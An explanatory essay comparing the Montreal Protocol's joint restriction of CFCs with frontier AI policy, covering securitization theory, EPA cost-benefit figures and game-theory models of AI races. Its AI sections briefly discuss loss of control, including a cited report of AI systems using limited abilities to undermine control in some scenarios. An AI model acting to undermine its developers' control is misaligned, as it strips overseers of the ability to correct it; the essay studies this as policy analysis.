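# Threat from a technology versus threat from a rival state: ozone policy and AI policy compared

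## What is the difference between a dangerous technology and a dangerous rival?

A government can regard a technology as dangerous for two reasons. The technology may do harm wherever people make or use it, or it may seem useful at home and dangerous only in the hands of another state.

Winds spread chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once used in spray cans and refrigerators, almost evenly through the world's air. A molecule that leaks from a refrigerator in Ohio therefore helps to thin the ozone layer over every country, including the United States. A government that fears a rival's lead in artificial intelligence (AI) expects harm from what the rival would do with that lead, but sees the same AI system in its own hands as protection. This difference changes what a state gains by holding back.

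### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used CFCs mostly in aerosol sprays, refrigerants, foams and solvents, according to *The Montreal Protocol*, a page by the climate policy group C2ES. CFCs are very stable, which made them useful in products but harmful as pollutants. The US government's *Brief Questions and Answers on Ozone Depletion* explains that they don't break down in the lower atmosphere or dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out and they last long enough to reach the stratosphere. Sunlight there splits them and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation, and the risks of losing it include skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the ozone treaties. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so even a complete ban works slowly.

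Governments phased out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, which twenty-four countries signed on 16 September 1987. It became the first treaty of any kind to be ratified universally, as UNEP's *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (2012) records. It now has 198 parties, each of which has committed to phasing out nearly 100 substances by set dates.

The Antarctic ozone hole still opens every year, and its size varies with the weather. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), reported that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica, and considers the recovery on track. But the treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, because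 negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that emissions from this exempt use are holding the recovery back.

### Frontier AI and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, describes general-purpose AI as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, from writing text to operating a computer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in a large network until the results improve. Nobody writes the system's rules by hand, and developers still understand its inner workings poorly. Building a leading system from scratch costs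 hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of developers small.

Of the harms people expect from frontier AI, loss of control comes closest to the CFC case. It means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it more broadly, to include cases in which people passively cede control. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, grades it by severity, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control.

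Sources disagree about how close the danger is. The *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems of that time lacked the capabilities to pose it. The Singapore text, from August 2026, gives slightly more cause for concern. It cites systems that used limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios, but treats these cases as evidence about components of loss of control, not as proof that today's systems could cause a full loss of control.

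### Where a threat comes from, and whom it would hit

Arguments about such dangers often mix up where the harm comes from, whom it would affect, and who must respond. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, a primer for students, separates them as "Security for whom? Security from what? And security by whom?" Security scholars use the term *referent object* for whatever people say is threatened and needs protection, such as a nation or humanity.

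CFCs damage the ozone layer, which harms everyone, and the countries that make and use CFCs have to act. When a rival state leads in AI, the harm comes from that state's government and falls on one nation or its allies. That nation's own government has to respond, because the rival is unlikely to. If people lost control of an AI system, the harm would come from the system itself and could affect anyone, but only the few states and companies able to build frontier AI can do much to prevent it.

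A threat's location is its source, which cannot be identified just by knowing the victim. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a state that fears AI-assisted biological weapons and makes its developers limit what their models can do in biology. The referent object, or the thing to be protected, is a single nation, but the source of the threat is the technology, and the limits make other countries safer too. Conversely, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" presents the whole "free world" as the thing to protect, but the danger it describes comes in large part from a rival state, China.

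A *technology threat* is harm that people expect from a technology itself, whoever makes or uses it. A *rival threat* is harm that one state expects from another state having a technology first or in greater strength. A government can tell them apart by asking itself two questions:

- Does my own use of it harm me?
- Would I be safer if only I stopped?

A country's CFC emissions thin the ozone over its own territory, so it benefits from giving up CFCs even if no other country does, because world emissions fall by its share. For a small country the benefit is tiny, and a cost-benefit analysis is needed to tell whether it justifies the expense. A state's accurate missiles, by contrast, do it no harm, and if it alone gives them up, it becomes weaker against a neighbour that keeps them.

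A state's own use of frontier AI can hurt it, because a system that escapes control may well harm the country that built it. Whether the state would be safer stopping alone is less clear, and depends on whether the lower risk of losing control outweighs the danger of a rival's lead. As a simplified example, suppose two states are level, and each runs an AI programme with an independent 10% chance of a loss of control that would ruin both. With both programmes running, the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If one state stops, the chance falls to 10%, but its rival takes the lead.

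More generally, let *p* be the chance that one programme ends in ruin, *D* the damage from ruin, and *R* the harm a state would suffer from its rival's lead if no ruin came. The expected harm is (2*p* − *p*²)*D* if the state carries on and *pD* + (1 − *p*)*R* if it stops alone. Stopping alone is safer exactly when *pD* is greater than *R*, that is, when the state has more to fear from its own programme than from its rival's lead. The model leaves out AI's benefits and treats the programmes as independent, although real developers copy one another's methods. It still shows that the second question has no fixed answer for AI, since two governments that agree on every technical fact could answer it differently because one distrusts its rival more.

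AI-assisted terrorism is closer to a threat from a technology than to a threat from a rival state. The attacker is not a state, and a model built in one country can help an attacker in that same country.

### Four responses

A state facing either threat can limit itself, limit the other side, do both or do neither.

| | Limits the rival | Leaves the rival free |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits itself** | Joint restriction | Unilateral restraint |
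| **Leaves itself free** | Denial | Competitive acceleration |

*Joint restriction* means that rival states agree to limit their own use or development of the same technology. The Montreal Protocol is the standard example. *Unilateral restraint* means that a state limits its own use or development whether or not others do, as the United States did in 1978 when it banned CFC propellants in spray cans, nine years before the Protocol. *Denial* means that a state tries to keep a technology from a rival without limiting itself, as the United States did in October 2022 when it imposed controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. *Competitive acceleration* means that each state speeds up its own development to avoid falling behind. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort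 that built the atomic bomb, to speed up work on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

A policy motivated by fear of a rival can also reduce the danger from the technology itself. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, the United States gave up its biological weapons to reduce the risk that such weapons would spread to its adversaries. This unilateral restraint lowered the risk of biological attack for the whole world. They similarly argue that if Washington made AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, the purpose would be to keep the models from China, but the same security would also protect them from criminals.

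### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

A threat has no political effect until someone describes it and someone else believes the description. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built a theory on this in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In the process they called *securitization*, a political actor presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something (the "referent object"), and measures that normal politics would rule out become acceptable. On their account, an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". The theory doesn't address whether the danger is real, so a successful securitization shows only that the actor persuaded the audience.

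Acceptance is the weak point of the theory, because it is hard to say whose acceptance counts. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, cites the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair failed to persuade the public but won Parliament's agreement, which was enough to go to war.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that in AI policy, the threat from a rival is especially easy to frame as a matter of national survival. Once policymakers equate a lead in AI with national security, ordinary choices about regulation take on those stakes, and the case against regulating becomes almost irresistible. The article notes that AI companies adopted the same language when the US government asked for advice on its AI plans. Amazon, for example, told officials that open markets served national security best. Amazon has commercial reasons to take that view, so its filing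 is better evidence that the language is useful than that the threat is real.

Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, used the term *macrosecuritization* for securitization that aims to protect humanity or another group larger than one nation. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, attempted this in 2023 with a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. States can easily present one another as threats, but an audience for a danger to everyone is hard to find. The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that past attempts at macrosecuritization failed mainly because great powers put national security first.

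Macrosecuritization can be directed at a rival as well as a technology. The "free world", a group larger than a nation, had a rival in the Cold War and has one again in Aschenbrenner's essay. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify that essay as national securitization, though under the broader definition it could equally count as macrosecuritization. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are wary of the word "humanity" for a related reason: a powerful state or a security elite can present its own interests as everyone's. A rival that suspects this will see a proposal for joint restriction as an attempt to deny it the technology.

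### Both threats at once

AI can pose both threats at once, and parts of the same government may describe it differently. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded the language of 25 American texts on AI. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, mentioned China 696 times, and 10.67% of its coded passages concerned militarization, while 3.34% concerned regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the shares were 1.60% for militarization and 20.32% for regulation.

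Governments may use the same word to mean different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which terms cluster around "safety" in policy documents from 2023 to 2025. The closest term was "health" in European Union texts, "robustness" in American ones, and "stability" in Chinese ones. They conclude that the three are governing different things under one name. That is a broad conclusion to draw from which words occur near each other in a chosen set of documents, and this evidence cannot show what officials privately fear. Negotiators over CFCs never had this problem of definition, because a CFC is the same molecule in every country. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) credits part of the Montreal Protocol's success to its clearly defined scope.

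Fear of losing control of AI could push governments towards an agreement like the Montreal Protocol, while fear of a rival's lead could push them to race. Governments now have grounds for both fears about the same technology. Fear of rivals can also sometimes end in restraint, as the American decision on biological weapons shows, so it is unclear how far the source of a threat determines the response.

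## Why did the ozone threat lead states to restrict together?

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest case in which rival states jointly restricted a technology because it harmed all of them. That shared harm does not fully explain the agreement, since climate change also comes from technology and governments have done far less about it. CFCs also turned out to be cheap to replace, and the treaty's drafters gave governments reasons to join that had little to do with protecting the ozone layer.

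### How a country's own emissions harmed it

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how CFCs could destroy ozone. The chlorine from CFCs acts as a catalyst, so it survives the reaction and can destroy more ozone. Less ozone lets through more ultraviolet-B, the band of sunlight between 290 and 320 nanometres. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) recounts that scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer only in 1971. By one estimate from that year, each 1% of ozone lost would cause 7,000 more cases a year. Because CFCs mix worldwide, a tonne does the same damage wherever it is released, as the OECD notes, so every country was exposed to its own emissions.

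The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), which assessed the rules that carried out the Protocol, estimated the harm CFCs would cause. It projected CFC use from growth in income per head, then estimated the resulting ozone loss and the cases of disease that the extra ultraviolet would cause. It projected that, without controls, ozone would fall by 50% or more by the end of the twenty-first century, causing about 178 million extra cases of the more common skin cancers, 890,000 extra cases of melanoma and 3.7 million extra deaths among Americans born before 2075.

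EPA converted the deaths to dollars by multiplying them by a statistical value of life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks of dying. The avoided skin cancers were worth between $1.4 trillion and $3.5 trillion, depending on how strict the controls were, and made up almost all of the American benefit. Crops and fish added only tens of billions.

### What the figures meant for the United States

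Sunstein reproduces the EPA's comparison of three futures, as given in the economist Scott Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*. In the middle case, the United States halves its CFC use and freezes its use of halons, a related group of fire-fighting chemicals, while other countries take no action. The dollar figures are in 1985 dollars and include only costs and benefits to the United States.

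| | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| US benefits | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| US costs | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| US net benefit | – | $1,352 billion | $3,554 billion |

EPA estimated that the benefits to the United States of acting alone would be about 65 times the costs. The estimate is shaky because it depends on the value of a life, the weight given to future deaths and guesses about CFC use a century ahead. Sunstein also acknowledges that EPA may have had an interest in a favourable answer. But the benefits of acting alone would still have exceeded the costs unless EPA had overstated them about 65-fold.

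The table shows that the ozone layer would be in almost the same state by 2100 if the United States acted alone as if no country acted, because growing emissions elsewhere would have outweighed the American cut. Acting alone would still have delayed the depletion, giving the country several decades of weaker ultraviolet radiation for its $21 billion. Other countries' participation would have added another $2.2 trillion in benefits at no extra cost to Americans.

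Sunstein denies that ozone was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, because the United States stood to gain from cutting ozone-depleting chemicals even if other countries did not.

The result doesn't hold for small countries, though. Take a country with one hundredth of the population and CFC use of the United States, but otherwise identical. Its cut would protect a hundredth as much ozone, for a hundredth as many people at home, so its benefit from acting alone would be a ten-thousandth of the American one, or about $137 million. Its cost would be a hundredth of the American $21 billion, or $210 million, so it would lose $73 million, even though its emissions harm its own people just as American emissions harm Americans. On these proportions, unilateral restraint pays only for a country more than about 1.5% of the size of the United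 States. Yet if every country cut, the same small country would get nearly $36 billion in benefits for its $210 million. Small countries did face a prisoner's dilemma, and a poor country probably faced a worse one, because it had less money to spend on distant risks. Sunstein adds that skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people, which left some governments with less to gain.

Before the Protocol, the United States made only the cheap cuts, although one would expect it to have gone further if acting alone paid so well. American consumers had already cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half when EPA banned CFC propellants in 1978, and the use of CFCs in refrigerators, foams and solvents continued as before. In 1982 some American delegates said that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have banned aerosols. Sunstein writes that the United States "essentially complied"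 with the Protocol before it existed, but this is hard to square with his own table. The Protocol measured its cuts from 1986 levels, eight years after the aerosol ban, and $21 billion of costs still lay ahead. EPA included the case of the United States acting alone "for comparison purposes only".

Cost-benefit analysis influenced the US position in 1987. EPA wanted strict controls, but President Reagan's budget office was sceptical. The Council of Economic Advisers, the president's own economists, then concluded in a study that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, by either industry's or EPA's estimate. That broke the deadlock inside the administration. EPA didn't publish its own final analysis until August 1988, eleven months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, so it can't have influenced the negotiators.

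Some critics doubt that totals like these explain what governments do. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a commentary on a later paper of his, objects that nationwide costs and benefits are a poor guide to political action. Daniel Magraw, responding to the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, also criticised cost-benefit analysis as a method. Sunstein replies to this sort of objection that officials and voters needed only a rough sense of the costs and benefits. They had one for ozone, because the harm was cancer, satellite maps showed a "hole", and giving up spray cans was no great hardship. The internal dispute of 1987 is fairly direct evidence for his view, at least for the United States.

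### Rivals at the negotiating table

There was plenty of rivalry in the ozone talks. After the American aerosol ban, Europe overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions. Britain earned foreign exchange from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers. When the United States began to press for a worldwide aerosol ban in 1983, it was asking other countries to take on costs that Americans had already borne. European leaders accused the Americans of "scare-mongering".

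Suspicion grew in 1986, when DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came out in favour of international limits. Officials in the European Community speculated that American firms had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. Americans complained that European firms were stalling to protect their dominance of the old market. Both sides had a point. Sunstein thinks it likely that American producers saw an advantage for themselves in the new chemicals, and DuPont openly worried that CFC production would move to countries outside any agreement. The United States had proposed a 95% cut and the Europeans a freeze, and they settled on a 50% cut.

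A treaty that measures cuts from a country's past production rewards countries that produced a lot, and some governments may have exploited this before the talks began. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, modelled this as a game between the United States and the rest of the world. They found evidence that both sides behaved strategically, though not to the same degree, and that the prospect of joint restriction therefore raised world CFC production for a while.

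The Soviet Union joined in 1988, during the Cold War, after insisting on a clause in Article 2 of the Protocol that accommodated its five-year plan. The clause let a country add to its 1986 baseline the output of CFC plants that were already under construction or under contract when the treaty opened for signature, provided that it finished them by the end of 1990 and kept its consumption below half a kilogram per person. The United States ratified the Protocol even though this clause let its main military adversary make more CFCs. It is hard to imagine the United States accepting a similar clause for missile factories. The extra Soviet CFCs added a little to the damage in every country, including the Soviet Union, but gave Moscow no power over other countries.

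China and India had a different objection. They pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of its CFCs, and both expected their own need for refrigeration to grow. *Lessons from Ozone*, a 2026 essay, says that from their point of view, rich countries were asking poorer competitors to forgo a technology that the rich countries had themselves used to grow rich. The 1987 text let developing countries increase their CFC use for ten years before they had to cut it, but neither government thought this was enough. India also feared depending on foreign companies for the substitutes, while the rich countries worried about handing over patented technology.

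Governments settled this in London in 1990 by agreeing to a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Contributions to the fund had reached $5 billion by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024).

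These quarrels were all about who would pay and who would sell the replacements. No government argued that it needed CFCs because a rival had them. Halons come closest to an exception, because armed forces also used them and the 1987 treaty only froze them while it halved CFCs. But a shortage of good substitutes could explain the weaker limit as well as military demand could, and within a few years the parties agreed to phase halons out.

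### Why staying out stopped paying

The small country in the example above would still rather leave the cuts in CFCs to others, and it could even profit from their restraint. If most countries stop making CFCs, a country outside the treaty can build factories to replace the closed ones and sell CFCs to the members. Economists call this shift in production leakage, and it can undo much of what the members achieve.

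Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains how the Montreal Protocol kept production from moving abroad. The treaty limits consumption as well as production, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a member can't close its own plants and import instead. It also bans members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals, or products that contain them, with non-members. The drafters planned to extend the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent, but the parties dropped this after experts judged it unworkable.

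A threat to cut off trade is often not credible, because the sanction also hurts the country that imposes it. But the ozone treaty's members had a reason to carry out their threat, since refusing to trade with countries outside the treaty kept production from moving to those countries. Barrett says that because the threat was credible, the members never had to use it.

The trade ban also put more pressure on nonmembers as more countries joined the treaty. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, which draws on Barrett's work, describes how each new member shrank the market open to nonmembers until a tipping point, when they were all but forced to join. In the example, the small country gains $73 million by leaving the cuts to others. Once exclusion from trade costs it more than that, it is better off joining. The ban turned a prisoner's dilemma into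 something close to an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the trade ban and how much to the money. *Lessons from Ozone* gives the fund most of the credit, while Barrett calls the trade ban the main incentive. The timing favours the fund for China and India, the two most important cases, because the trade limits were already in the 1987 text and both countries stayed out until the fund was agreed in London. But both had large home markets, and the trade limits came into force only in stages, so we can infer less from their refusal about how smaller countries weighed the two.

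### CFC-11 and the case of a single offender

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, eight years after the Protocol had banned its production everywhere. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China using measurements of the air over South Korea and Japan. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, attributed it to illegal production and use there. According to the Stimson Center, China took some early, targeted action against violators, although the campaigners wanted more oversight worldwide. By 2021 measurements showed that emissions were falling again.

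For a few years, China was the main new source of CFC-11, which harmed every country. A state that fears a rival's weapons often builds more of its own, but no state responded to China's emissions by making CFC-11. It's hard to see what a state would have gained by doing so, since its emissions would have thinned the ozone over its own territory too. The remedy was for China to enforce a ban it had already accepted. China had its own reasons to do this, because the emissions harmed it and the firms were breaking its laws.

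It helped that violations could be detected from abroad. Anyone with a sensitive enough instrument can measure CFC-11 in the air, so foreign scientists could discover the breach without entering a Chinese factory.

This was a mild test of the treaty. The offenders were companies, according to the campaigners, and the Chinese government never claimed a right to resume production. If a large state openly left the Protocol, the others would still have no reason to copy it, but they might find it much harder to make that state stop production.

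### Climate change, where the threat has the same location

Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere much as CFCs do. American emissions warm the United States as well as other countries, and the danger doesn't depend on a hostile rival. If where a threat comes from were enough to make states restrict together, the climate treaties should look like the ozone treaty.

Shared environmental threats don't always lead states to restrict together. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set a target for industrialised countries to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012, but set no limits for developing countries. Sunstein calculates the treaty's costs and benefits for the United States, using estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer in 1990 dollars. If every party complied, the country would pay $325 billion and gain $12 billion. If it complied alone, it would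 pay the same and gain roughly nothing. The Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty of this kind, and no president ever asked it to ratify Kyoto.

These figures reflect Kyoto's small effect as well as the harm expected from climate change. Nordhaus and Boyer put the worldwide cost of climate change at around $4 trillion, but expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. A treaty that prevents so little of the harm will look like a bad bargain however serious the harm is. The estimates are also old, and were low even for their time. In 2006, the Stern Review, commissioned by the British government, put the possible losses at 5% to 20% of world output. Sunstein presents the American figures as what officials believed when they made their decisions, without vouching for them.

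He is more persuasive on who gets hurt. An agreement has its best chance, he argues, when the countries that contribute most to a problem also have the most to lose from it. The United States was in that position with ozone. For climate change, the projections he cites, again from Nordhaus and Boyer, ran the other way:

| | Share of world CO₂ emissions, 2000 | Projected loss of GDP from 2.5°C of warming |
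|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.6% | 0.45% |
| China | 14.7% | 0.22% |
| Russia | 5.7% | a gain of 0.65% |
| India | 5.6% | 4.93% |

Nordhaus and Boyer expected the two largest emitters, China and the United States, to lose least from gradual warming, apart from Russia, which they expected to gain. If warming were catastrophic, they expected China and the United States each to lose 22.1% of GDP. But for officials who thought mainly about gradual warming, their own country's interests gave little reason to act quickly.

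Economic rivalry also did more damage to the climate talks than to the ozone talks. In its resolution, the Senate complained of "trade disadvantages" and demanded that developing countries accept limits on the same schedule. The Montreal Protocol didn't meet that standard either, because it gave developing countries an extra ten years. But it committed them to the same end point, while Kyoto set no emission limits for them at all.

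Barrett finds Kyoto weak at every point where Montreal was strong. Kyoto's limits lasted five years, while a coal plant lasts 40 or 50. A country that missed its target was in effect supposed to punish itself, by making up the shortfall in the next period with a 30% penalty, but it could bargain for a looser target in that period or just miss again. Canada ratified and by 2005 was about 30 percentage points over its limit. Copying Montreal's trade ban would not have been easy, because making almost any factory product involves burning fuel. To tax imports by their carbon, a government has to know how each product was made, and the ozone negotiators had given up on that problem even for CFCs.

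The 2015 Paris Agreement relies on measures that countries choose for themselves. The United States has left it twice, the second time on 27 January 2026. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by nearly 75% between 1990 and 2024. Some governments have still bound themselves to cuts. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed on a legally binding cut of 90% from 1990 levels by 2040, a larger cut than one would expect from the Kyoto figures.

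### How much the location explains

One popular explanation is that the ozone treaty succeeded because CFCs were cheap to replace. Sunstein's tables allow a rough check of this, though he warns that two treaties make only two data points. If the Montreal Protocol had cost the United States $325 billion, as much as Kyoto, its benefits would still have been more than ten times its cost, and even acting alone would have left the country about $1 trillion better off. If Kyoto had cost only $21 billion, as much as Montreal, it would still have been a loss, because its benefits were $12 billion. (The two sets of figures use dollars from five years apart, but the difference is too small to change these results.) By these estimates, the United States gained from the ozone treaty because CFCs threatened Americans so badly and the treaty would remove nearly all of the threat, and the low cost increased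 that gain.

Low costs mattered more in practice than in theory because the companies that would bear them had lobbyists, while future cancer patients had none. The costs did not look trivial in advance. Benedick (2005), formerly the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the treaty accepted substantial short-term costs to guard against dangers that were still speculative. American producers dropped their opposition in 1986, apparently after progress on substitutes. Cheap substitutes were not purely a matter of luck, because the treaty lowered their cost by guaranteeing a market for them and, as Barrett notes, the firms that made CFCs were the ones best placed to make the replacements.

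The source of the threat explains less about why most other countries restricted CFCs. Britain resisted until its main producer expected to profit from the new chemicals. China and India wanted money from the fund, and small countries had to consider the trade ban. CFCs harmed all of these countries, but for many the harm from their own emissions was too small to justify acting alone.

The best evidence on this comes from hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases that replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases and so contribute to climate change. Kyoto covered them, with little effect. In 2008 Barrett suggested that such industrial gases would be better controlled under a separate agreement modelled on Montreal. Governments took a similar approach in 2016, when they added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol itself through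 the Kigali Amendment. It commits both rich and poor countries to phase HFCs down, on different schedules and with help from the same fund. By January 2026, 172 countries had ratified it. The US Senate approved it in 2022 with the votes of more than 20 Republicans. Donald Trump, who took the country out of the Paris Agreement in both his terms, had already signed the law that cuts HFCs in the United States.

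Carbon dioxide and HFCs both threaten the climate, and in both cases the threat comes from the substance rather than from a rival state. Yet governments agreed to restrict HFCs, which a limited number of companies make and know how to replace. They did so through the Montreal Protocol, which already had funding and trade rules. This suggests that substitutes and treaty design are the main reasons ozone policy went so much further than climate policy. The source of the threat mattered in a more basic way. Because CFCs gave no state power over another, rivals could treat the whole dispute as a matter of cost and offer each other longer deadlines, bigger baselines and cash without feeling less safe.

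## How does fear of a rival change a state's best choice?

Restraint is harder for states when a technology gives one of them power over another, which CFCs never did. A small model can illustrate why. Its numbers are invented, so its patterns matter more than its exact values.

### Two states, two choices

Two states each choose whether to restrain themselves or accelerate. A state that accelerates gains a benefit *b*, such as economic growth, and does harm *h* to each state. If only one state accelerates, it gains a further *r* from being ahead, and the other state loses *r*. If both make the same choice, neither gets ahead.

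If the rival restrains itself, a state gets 0 from restraint and *b* − *h* + *r* from accelerating. If the rival accelerates, the state gets −*h* − *r* from restraint and *b* − 2*h* from accelerating. The gain from accelerating is *b* − *h* + *r* in both cases, so the state's best choice doesn't depend on what the rival does. Accelerating is better whenever *b* + *r* is greater than *h*.

The table shows one state's payoffs when *b* is 2 and *h* is 5.

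| | Both restrain | Only this state accelerates | Only the rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rivalry (*r* = 0) | 0 | −3 | −5 | −8 |
| Rivalry (*r* = 4) | 0 | 1 | −9 | −8 |

Without rivalry, accelerating leaves a state 3 worse off whatever the other does, so it restrains itself even if the other does not. The United States was in roughly this position on CFCs. But when *r* is 4, accelerating leaves a state 1 better off whatever the other does. Both states therefore accelerate and end up at −8, when both could have had 0 by restraining themselves. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and rivalry alone produces it, since the technology's benefit and harm are unchanged.

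The rivalry adds no value overall, since whatever one state gains from being ahead, the other loses. But it makes stopping alone a bad choice. A state that leaves the race by itself lowers its own payoff from −8 to −9 and raises its rival's from −8 to 1.

A prisoner's dilemma can also arise without rivalry, as it did for small countries that used CFCs. If *r* is 0 and *h* is only 1.5, a state gains 0.5 by accelerating, but both states end up at −1 if both do. Money can help with this problem, as it did with ozone. Paying a military rival is harder, because the money may help it get ahead.

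If a technology is dangerous enough, the danger outweighs the rivalry. When *b* is 2 and *r* is 4, each state restrains itself once *h* is above 6, even if the other does not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) looks for similar thresholds for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause, and the paper calculates how large the losses must be before each combination of strategies serves the states' own interests.

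### When the first to accelerate does most of the harm

So far each state has added the same amount of harm. Suppose instead that the first to accelerate causes 8 units of harm to each state and the second adds only 2 more, with *b* still at 2 and *r* at 4. If the rival restrains itself, accelerating gives a state 2 − 8 + 4 = −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets from restraint. If the rival accelerates, restraint gives −12 and accelerating gives −8. Each state now wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, which makes this an assurance game.

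Loss of control could work like this, because a second escaped AI system would add little harm if the first was already causing ruin. Suppose ruin does 10 units of harm and each state's programme has an independent 80% chance of causing it. The first programme then adds 8 units of expected harm and the second adds 1.6. If ruin instead does 50 units of harm and each programme has a 10% chance of causing it, the first adds 5 and the second adds 4.5. Total expected harm is nearly the same in both cases, but the second case is almost a prisoner's dilemma again. Governments that think a race would almost certainly end in disaster are therefore more likely to be in an assurance game than governments that see a small chance of a larger disaster.

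In the assurance game, a state's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the state puts that chance above two-thirds. Neither state wants to cheat on a rival that is keeping its word, so verification that provides good evidence of restraint is enough to sustain it. But a false alarm can start a race that neither state wanted.

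In the prisoner's dilemma, evidence of a rival's restraint does not by itself change a state's best choice, because a state that is certain of that restraint still gains 1 by accelerating. Verification can help only if it leads to a response. Suppose that whenever inspectors detect cheating, they do so early enough for the other state to catch up completely. A state caught cheating then gets −8 instead of 1, so cheating has a worse expected outcome than restraint once the chance of detection exceeds one in nine. The threat to respond is credible because the other state prefers −8 to −9.

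*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on safeguards built into AI chips, models a race between two blocs in which either can break an agreement and restart the race. It judges an agreement by how much the first bloc to break it improves its own chance of winning. The paper warns that agreements that only verify restraint could become unstable and dangerous, because states could still break out of them suddenly.

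Scholars disagree about which game describes AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* credits Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, with the argument that AI is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game, because a race makes great-power war and loss of control more likely. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and reject that case. One of their objections is that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. This objection would be irrelevant in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where the opponent races anyway, but it could be decisive in an assurance game.

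### The security dilemma

A state may want a lead only to protect itself. In the model, being ahead then adds nothing to its payoff, while being behind still subtracts 4. With harm of 5 from each state that accelerates, accelerating alone gives −3, and holding back while the rival accelerates gives −9. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which restraint is the better choice if the state thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one in four. Two purely defensive states should therefore find it fairly easy to avoid a race, provided each knows that the other is defensive.

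*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why states often don't know whether a rival will cooperate. It starts from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but one who expects a companion to run off after a rabbit does better to chase a rabbit too. States face two further difficulties. A government can't bind its successors, so a rival that is satisfied today may not be satisfied later. And much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe, which is the security dilemma.

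Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to protect its shipping, but any fleet big enough to do this could also threaten other countries' coasts, trade and colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. But the Germans noticed that the British fleet could still attack their colonies and trade.

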